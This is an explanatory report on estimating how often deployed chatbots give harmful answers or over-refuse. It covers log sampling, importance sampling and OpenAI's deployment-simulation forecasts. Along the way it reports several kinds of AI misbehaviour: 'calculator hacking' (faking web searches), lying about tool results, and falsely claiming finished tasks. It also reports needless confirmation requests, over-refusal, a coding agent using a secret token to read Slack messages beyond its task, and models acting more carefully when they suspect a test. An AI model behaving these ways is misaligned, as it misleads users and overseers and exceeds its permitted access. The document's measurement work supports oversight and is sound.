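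In production, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas. The researchers also tested different exponents in a simulation with 10,000 labels. Compared with ignoring the score, an exponent of 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. An exponent of 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but made the estimate depend heavily on a few items with very large weights. An exponent of 4 made the interval wider than ignoring the score did. The researchers recommend piloting a new metric for a few days and choosing the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

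They also simulated a risk score that became less accurate over time. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by as much as 63%. A developer can therefore use a mediocre filter to choose which turns to label, even though the filter would label them poorly itself.

### Why flagged conversations are not enough

Many companies already have people review conversations that a filter has flagged, but those reviews alone aren't enough to calculate prevalence. If nobody reads unflagged turns, their *π* is zero and no weight can correct for that. In the example, reading all 10,000 flagged turns would find 400 harmful ones (4%) and establish that prevalence is at least 0.04%, but the true total of harmful turns could be 410 or 4,000.

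Trends in flagged harm are just as hard to interpret. If an updated filter catches 400 of the 500 harmful answers instead of 300, confirmed harm rises by a third even though the model hasn't changed.

Social media companies learned to keep these two measurements apart. Facebook's "proactive rate" measures how much of the content it acts on was found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) put the rate for hate speech at over 97%, but acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The calculation leaves out content that neither the software nor a user reported.

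### How online platforms estimate prevalence

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube estimate how much violating content people see by sampling views. Facebook (2019) explains that harm depends on how many people see a post, so a post with a million views should be a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Most chatbot replies have only one reader, so the natural equivalent of a view is a single assistant turn.

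According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), the company draws random or stratified samples of views. At least two people review each view, and a third settles disagreements. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.11% to 0.12% of views on Facebook, and hate speech 0.02% to 0.03%. For terrorist propaganda, suicide and self-injury, and sales of drugs and firearms, it reported only that prevalence was "at most 0.05%". A random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to support such a bound. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's controls and the calculation of the figures, but not the company's description of its sampling method.

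YouTube's system is closer to the stratified example. It estimates a "violative view rate", which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the proportion of views, excluding spam, that go to videos breaking the site's rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes a classifier that sorts videos into four levels of risk, with a fifth group for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. Each day YouTube samples views from all five groups, and people check the videos. YouTube then adjusts the next day's sample sizes using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests that 30 days might work better when rates are changing quickly.

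Barnett tested the design on a made-up population with a violation rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk group contained 80% of views but received about half of the 4,000 daily labels. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a plain random sample of the same size. The gain is modest for one day, but averaging over a quarter makes the estimate much more precise. For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube reported a rate of 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

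Barnett judged the method statistically sound but had no access to YouTube's underlying data and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews. Reviewing practice can affect an estimate as much as sampling does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

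A chatbot developer could copy YouTube's design almost directly, with a separate group for turns that the filter can't score. The main difficulty is that many chatbot harms are rarer than violations on YouTube. YouTube labels roughly 364,000 views a quarter. At a violation rate of 0.18%, even a plain random sample of that size would include about 655 violations. OpenAI forecast harassment by GPT-5.6 in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, so a random sample of 364,000 turns would contain about 31 cases, and it would probably contain no cases of a harm that occurs once in a million turns.

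### Estimating the chance of a rare reply

Even a better sample of logged turns cannot include replies that the model could have given but didn't. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that declines a request once may answer it on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small or medium-sized models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

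Generating 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>

Here *k* is the number of replies, and *h*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if reply *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model would write that reply with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, and the altered one with probability *q*<sub>i</sub>. The estimate uses the same correction as inverse-probability weighting, but applies it to possible replies instead of logged turns. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the results of brute-force sampling, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

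The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as ChatGPT. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording of a request is therefore a poor guide to the rate across all the ways users might phrase it.

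*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training an altered model, without needing examples of the rare event. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But on the smaller of the two models tested, with 128 replies per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Both models were tiny by current standards, at about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check.

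Finding a good altered model is the hard part. If the model often produces one kind of harmful answer but almost never produces another, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of generating realistic examples of rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat simply collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training a model on them. That approach is least practical when the behaviour is very rare.

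Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem, the chance that a random input makes a small model produce one particular word or word fragment. They found that importance sampling did better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extending it into the tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in the distribution-fitting method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent. This can bias the estimate when the parts are uncorrelated but not independent.

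### Extrapolating from a small set of requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test set of requests. They estimate the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger, and the largest tends to grow predictably as the number of requests increases.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10<sup>−3</sup>) chance. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. The method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a 10<sup>−2.25</sup> chance, or 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. Jones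 and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest-scoring requests in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern, but doesn't guarantee it.

The tests of these forecasts mainly used model-written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Other forecasts estimated the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment would be harmful. Those made from 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

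The forecasts are accurate enough to help decide whether a risk needs more investigation, but not to detect whether the harmful-answer rate has halved. They also describe the riskiest request, or the chance of at least one failure, whereas prevalence is an average over all turns. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword to save computation, which can miss other ways of giving the same information.

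The strongest assumption is that later requests will come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it. Angell and colleagues got good forecasts for unseen requests with a related method, but those requests were paraphrases from the same pool of 7,725, so their test doesn't show whether forecasts hold when the distribution changes. Ten requests also provide little information about the tail, so a different test set could give a noticeably different forecast.

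### Failures that no sample will show

To rule out a failure rate of one in ten million with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to check 30 million conversations and find no failures. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about ten failures daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for these cases, but it works only if a filter can detect the danger. If a filter marked 1% of the 30 million conversations and never missed this kind of failure, people could label only the 300,000 it marked. But to confirm that it never missed one, someone would have to search the other 29.7 million. There may be no reason to expect the filter to mark a failure that nobody has seen before.

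Larger samples of old logs don't help measure failures that depend on new abilities. If a chatbot becomes able to send emails or make payments, its old logs contain no turns in which it could have sent the wrong person's medical records or emptied an account. No weighting of those logs can recover the rate of such failures, and replaying the old conversations through the new model may never create the situations in which they occur. Developers have to look for these failures with tests written for the new ability, then measure their rate once people start using it.

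## Replaying logged conversations through a new model

Logs show how a model behaved after release, but developers need to estimate a new model's error rates before deciding whether to release it. Deployment simulation does this by keeping the start of a logged conversation, discarding the old model's reply, and having the new model write its own. Williams and colleagues tested this method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared their forecasts with what later happened in ChatGPT. They forecast harmful content and misconduct, not refusals, but the same procedure could measure over-refusal.

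### From a logged turn to a forecast

The procedure has six steps:

1. Researchers draw user turns at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen user message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
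4. The researchers add anything important to their list of categories, then freeze the grader's instructions for each category.
5. The graders label every new reply. The share they flag in a category is the forecast for that category.
6. If the developer releases the model, the researchers run the same audit and graders on its real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 which fertiliser suits tomatoes, gets an answer, and then asks how much ammonium nitrate is safe to keep in a garden shed. If the sample includes the second question, GPT-5.4 receives both questions along with GPT-5.2's answer to the first, and replies to the second. Williams and colleagues write 5.4 → 5.2 for GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic.

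Freezing the graders matters because a team that could rewrite them after release could make almost any forecast look accurate. Changes elsewhere in the pipeline can also make a forecast impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts from a pipeline it called "still experimental". By the time GPT-5.6 came out, the pipeline had changed so much that OpenAI said it could not fairly validate those forecasts.

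Williams and colleagues know of only one new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during the study. This was "calculator hacking", first seen in GPT-5.1, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it detected the behaviour, so it would have done so before release. But calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, so this is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rare.

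### How accurate the forecasts were

The study's 1.3 million conversations include about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Four deployments allow three forecasts, because each forecast requires replaying an earlier model's conversations through a newer one. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned.

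Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the resulting 60 pairs. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 turns, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and realised rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same gives about 0.87.

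Six of the 20 categories show how mixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts were. All rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
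| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right, and it predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

They had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that nothing changes between models. It did not. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave a *p*-value of 0.66. (A value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence for simulation.)

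The scoring rule explains how a method can win more categories and still lose on average. For a forecast *p*, and *K* flagged turns among *N*, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better, since it means the observed count was unsurprising given the forecast. An error of a factor of two raises the score about a hundred times as much when the true rate is 200 per 100,000 as when it is 2. Simulation therefore trailed the baseline by more on fabricated facts, where it was off by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have had the better average score.

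The two methods were about equally accurate for harmful content. Simulation was more accurate in seven of the eleven categories, including hate and violent wrongdoing, but its larger errors on harassment and emotional reliance slightly outweighed those gains. A developer that only wanted to predict how much disallowed content GPT-5.4 would produce could have done about as well by reusing GPT-5.2's figures.

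The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the pipeline and registered a second set in April 2026. They scored the second set, which they registered after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They also found a transcription error in the registered baseline, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Simulation had been ahead on average with the wrong figure (*p* = 0.20), but fell behind after the correction.

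Simulation has an advantage when rates change. It beat the previous-rate baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the realised rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Over all three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large. In the categories where both methods were available, it did so more often than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The previous-rate baseline can't predict the direction of a change.

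But a developer can't tell in advance which of the two groups a category belongs to, and has to decide whether to believe a predicted change. For harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the forecast was at least 1.5 times lower than GPT-5.2's rate, but the realised rate went up. A developer could reasonably treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate, and keep the old rate as the best guess until the investigation is done.

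### The replay environment and the changed prompts

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separate the two with a second replay, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own traffic. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

(5.4 → 5.2) / realised = [(5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4)] × [(5.4 → 5.4) / realised]

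The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed prompts, since the model and the replay environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. The second compares replayed and real replies from the same model to the same population of prompts, so it measures how faithful the environment is. Because the ratios multiply, the two errors can partly cancel. If a poor environment halved a rate and the older prompts raised it by 50%, the forecast would be 75% of the true rate, compared with 50% from the environment error alone.

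The environment caused the largest errors, although the researchers had expected changed prompts to be a major problem. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so a poor copy of the product could easily suppress it.

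Removing personal details can also distort a replay. OpenAI suspected that this step had inflated the rate of fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 simulation, and that the effect differed in size between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

One remedy is to compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so that errors common to both cancel. For harassment, replaying conversations through GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6, far below its realised rate of 56.0. GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 was 35% below GPT-5.2's realised rate but only 3% below its simulated rate. The realised rate rose by 13% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so the comparison between simulations still predicted the wrong direction, but it was much less misleading. OpenAI adopted this approach for its GPT-5.6 forecasts.

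An analyst could also multiply the old realised rate by the simulated change. For harassment, this would have given 54.4, against a true figure of 63.4. But it would have made the GPT-5.4 forecast more accurate in only about half of the nine harmful-content categories with the necessary published figures.

Developers can estimate the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories and mostly consistent with chance. Nobody can measure the effect of changed prompts in advance, because that requires traffic from the new model. This effect was small for successive models in one series, used in one product, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would stay small if a new model could do very different things.

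Tools make a faithful replay much harder. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate tool responses for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one, and would pick wrongly 50% of the time if the simulation were perfect. The judge picked wrongly 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, compared with 11.6% when it did not.

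But results vary between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replays of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, and the simulated version won 42.6% of comparisons.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers, who can't replay ChatGPT's traffic, can use WildChat instead. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply. They compared the resulting rates with those in ChatGPT after each model's release. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

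These results are surprisingly good for conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Simulation's failure to beat the previous-rate baseline also matters less to outsiders. They usually don't know the previous rate, so a figure that is wrong by a factor of two or three may be the best they can get.

Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, separately analyzed the three models above plus o3 and GPT-5. Their analysis covers 19 categories, so its figures aren't interchangeable with the main study's. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. Within a category, the WildChat rates tended to put the five models in roughly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.57.

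The predictions were worst for the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that the raw errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that gap, because they report an average error of only 3.6 times across all the misconduct categories, most of which are among the six. Poorer predictions are to be expected for these six, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns and hardly any would have involved a tool.

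None of those six categories concerns harmful content, so WildChat may be a better guide to under-refusal than its overall average suggests.

External researchers also can't see the models' private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the companion analysis. Refusals and harmful answers are mostly visible in the reply, so access to private reasoning should matter less for them.

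Replaying WildChat, unlike replaying private logs, allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This shows only that the tests agree with each other, because the researchers had no production rates for the other companies' models to compare them with. WildChat also consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may predict the behavior of those models better than that of others.

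### Using replay to measure over-refusal

None of the 20 categories covers over-refusal. The closest is "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task. A model could refuse every question about medication and still score perfectly on all 20. OpenAI does measure over-refusal, but its published results for GPT-6 Astra come from a separate set of difficult conversations. The method could also measure over-refusal, since OpenAI describes it as applicable to "any deployment-time model property".

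The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes close to such a measurement. The developers of Beam, an open-weight language model, tested it on 100,000 English prompts from single-turn conversations in the public version of WildChat, and it refused 2.3% of them. They note that some of the prompts may be harmful, so 2.3% is only an upper limit on how often Beam wrongly refused a prompt in the sample. They also removed exact duplicates, so a prompt that users sent a thousand times counts once. This keeps spam from dominating the result, but it makes the figure a refusal rate for distinct prompts rather than for the traffic as a whole.

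To calculate an over-refusal rate from replayed conversations, people have to check which of the refused requests were benign, as they do with logged replies. The current model can answer the same prefixes, so each request needs only one label for both models. A debatable label then affects both rates in the same way.

Using the same prefixes also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that the current model refuses 200 of 100,000 benign requests and the candidate refuses 150, and that 120 of these refusals are to the same requests. Then 80 requests drew a refusal only from the current model and 30 only from the candidate. The over-refusal rate has fallen by 0.05 percentage points, and the standard error of that change is approximately

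√(80 + 30) / 100,000 = 0.010 percentage points

With separate samples of 100,000 requests, the standard error of the difference would be √(200 + 150) / 100,000, or 0.019 percentage points. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would take samples about three times as large. The gain from pairing depends on how often the two models refuse the same requests, and it can be negligible. OpenAI found that pairing made little difference when it compared logged and replayed GPT-5.5 replies for harmful content.

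Refusals depend on the replay environment. If ChatGPT can open web pages but the replay can't, the candidate will decline to read a link it would have read in the product. If the privacy software has replaced a plumber's name with a blank, a request for his phone number may look like an attempt to track someone down. The system prompt and randomness setting also need to match the product's. Kireyev found that Vicuna-13B refused a request for a gangster's speech in one conversation and answered the identical request in another. One reply per prefix is still enough to estimate an average rate, but not to tell whether the model would always refuse a particular request.

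The analyst also has to decide whether to include the classifiers around the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 17.4% of a set of difficult but benign prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Replaying the prompts through the model alone would have missed almost three-quarters of the refusals users would experience. Replaying prefixes through the whole system avoids this gap, as long as the log records which layer stopped each reply.

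### What a single reply leaves out

Deployment simulation generates one reply and stops, so it can't show what the user would have done next. This matters for refusals because they change the rest of the conversation. In about half of the groups that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. Other users persist. In one group of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

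A stricter model will therefore cause retries that are missing from the old log. Suppose users make 10,000 benign opening requests. The old model refuses 20 of them, and the new model would refuse 100. Half of the refused users retry once, and each model refuses half of those retries.

| | Replay on the old log | Real deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Second attempts | 10 | 50 |
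| Refusals by the new model | 100 + 5 | 100 + 25 |
| Over-refusal rate | 1.05% | 1.24% |

The replay underestimates the rate by about a sixth, which is small compared with the other errors in these forecasts. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. But refusal was not one of their categories, and the user's next message depends especially directly on the reply when the model refuses. Even with an accurate rate per turn, we would not know how many people eventually got their answer. This matters because a user who succeeds on the second attempt has lost far less than one who gives up.

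The old model's refusals also remain in the prefixes. A candidate that would have answered the original question may instead receive a reworded version, after a refusal that appears to be its own. It may repeat that refusal to stay consistent with it, or treat the rewording as an attempt to get around its rules. Either would make a lenient model look stricter than it would be in deployment. Conversely, if the old model has already written half of a scam email, the candidate may finish it even if it would have refused the original request, which would make it look more lenient.

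Some of these turns make no sense to replay. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. A blank message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused. A new model given the same blank message may ask what the user wants, which a careless grader could count as an over-refusal.

The comparison between prefixes from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 includes any such effects, but those two models probably refuse many of the same things. WildChat's prefixes contain refusals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may differ much more from a current model in what they refuse. An analyst can test how much this matters by replaying each turn that follows a refusal both as logged and with the refused exchange removed. This works only for messages that still make sense without that exchange, which rules out follow-ups such as "why not?"

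## How often deployed models give harmful answers

OpenAI appears to be the only major developer that publishes how often its chatbot gives harmful answers in real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll had no such figures for the other three companies in their comparison.

### The GPT-5.6 forecasts

In July 2026, OpenAI published forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, would give disallowed replies. To make them, it had the model write the last reply in logged conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI expected 8.6 turns in every 100,000 to violate its harassment policy. It also expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, and disallowed replies about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It expected the average violation rate across all categories to stay about the same.

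These prevalence figures are shares of all assistant turns in the sample. The sample excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations that include images or other media. Automated graders assigned the labels, which OpenAI warns may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

The rates cover what the model wrote, before any outer safeguard could stop it. In the product, OpenAI also scans some conversations and blocks unsafe replies as the model writes them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update, mentions another filter meant to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. So users probably see disallowed sexual content in fewer than 0.07% of turns, but the forecasts don't estimate how many fewer.

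OpenAI singled out sexual content and mental health because only those two changes were statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of flagged replies, the test calculates how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly between two equally safe models. Suppose each model wrote 100,000 replies, and the graders flagged 50 from GPT-5.5 and 70 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. That result would be significant at OpenAI's cut-off of 10%, but not at the more common 5%.

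OpenAI also did not correct for testing many categories at once. Williams and colleagues tracked 11 kinds of harmful content. If nothing had really changed, 11 independent tests at the 10% level would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one significant result and a 30% chance of producing two or more. Fisher's test is stricter than its stated level when counts are small, so the true chances would be somewhat lower. A loose test is sensible as an alarm, since a developer would rather investigate a false increase than miss a real one. But a significant result from such a test is much weaker evidence that replies about mental health had improved.

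The replay adds error of its own, a median factor of 1.2 in OpenAI's check with GPT-5.5. To judge whether the larger errors in rare categories could be due to chance, OpenAI combined the number of flagged replies in production, *k*<sub>p</sub>, and in the simulation, *k*<sub>s</sub>, into an effective count:

*k* = 1 / (1/*k*<sub>p</sub> + 1/*k*<sub>s</sub>)

If the true rates were identical, the measured rates would be within a factor of e<sup>1.645/√*k*</sup> of each other about 90% of the time. With 50 flags on each side, *k* is 25 and the factor is 1.4. With nine on each side, about the number expected for harassment in 100,000 turns, the factor is 2.2. In a sample of that size, a replay environment that wrongly halved the harassment rate would often pass the check.

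The factor of 1.2 also leaves out any change in what users ask once the new model is available. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues checked against later traffic were off by a median factor of 1.5. An error of that size would put GPT-5.6 Sol's true harassment rate at either 5.7 or 12.9 per 100,000 turns.

Comparisons with older models are even less certain. Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, more than seven times the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may produce fewer violations, but OpenAI significantly changed its simulation pipeline in the meantime, and part of the gap could come from that change.

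The same pipeline change prevented OpenAI from checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it made the forecasts with the old pipeline and measured the production rates with the new one. A mismatch could come from a bad forecast or from the change in measurement. Running the old graders on GPT-5.5's real traffic might have helped show which.

### Later OpenAI releases

OpenAI said in July that it would prioritize checking its forecasts in future system cards, but it published no traffic forecast for the August version of GPT-5.6. That version did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI reports that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, but it gives neither the rates nor the number of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, it would have needed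 about 390,000 turns from each model. ChatGPT could easily supply that many, but a small trial could have missed such a rise.

In September, OpenAI published no forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT for GPT-6 Astra. Neither OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), nor the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists a forecast among its sections on model safety. GPT-5.4 is the latest of these models with published rates from its own traffic after release.

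OpenAI forecast how often its coding agent, Codex, would misbehave when running GPT-6 Astra. The company replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees through Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated monitor read each model's private reasoning. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI counts misbehaviour as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

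These percentages measure something different from the ChatGPT ones, though they look similar. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The request was harmless, so Astra was right to accept it and this isn't an under-refusal. All the tasks came from OpenAI staff, and OpenAI cautions against reading the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

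The replays may also make Astra look better than it would be in real use. Its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, and models may behave more carefully when a task looks like a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that evaluation awareness explains the improvement, although such awareness may not always appear in the written reasoning.

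### Suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of a mental-health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also estimates how far a model update reduced "non-compliant" replies, those that did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October 2025. The baseline is the 15 August version of GPT-5.

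| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

The rows overlap because one person or message can show several of these signs. In the suicide row, the user share includes only people whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible planning or intent. The message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

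OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, those mistakes alone would account for the whole 0.01% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says the percentages are its best current estimates and may change materially. It does not say which conversations it left out.

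OpenAI doesn't give the share of non-compliant replies in real traffic before or after the update, so a fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The only absolute scores it published come from deliberately difficult test conversations, on which compliance ranged from 27% to 77% for the previous GPT-5 model and from 91% to 97% for the new one. The fall in real traffic may not come entirely from the new model, because OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations that started with other models to safer ones. For self-harm, it explicitly attributes the fall to both the new model and the additional safeguards.

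A non-compliant reply isn't necessarily an under-refusal. OpenAI wants the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide the person towards professional help. If someone writes that they want to die and the model curtly refuses to discuss it, the reply contains nothing dangerous but still fails that standard. Even an absolute non-compliance rate would therefore count cold or unhelpful replies along with harmful ones.

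Clinicians also disagree about which replies are acceptable. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental-health conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each reviewer had judged half the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. This level of agreement is enough to detect a large improvement, but the failure rate could depend heavily on which clinician judged the replies.

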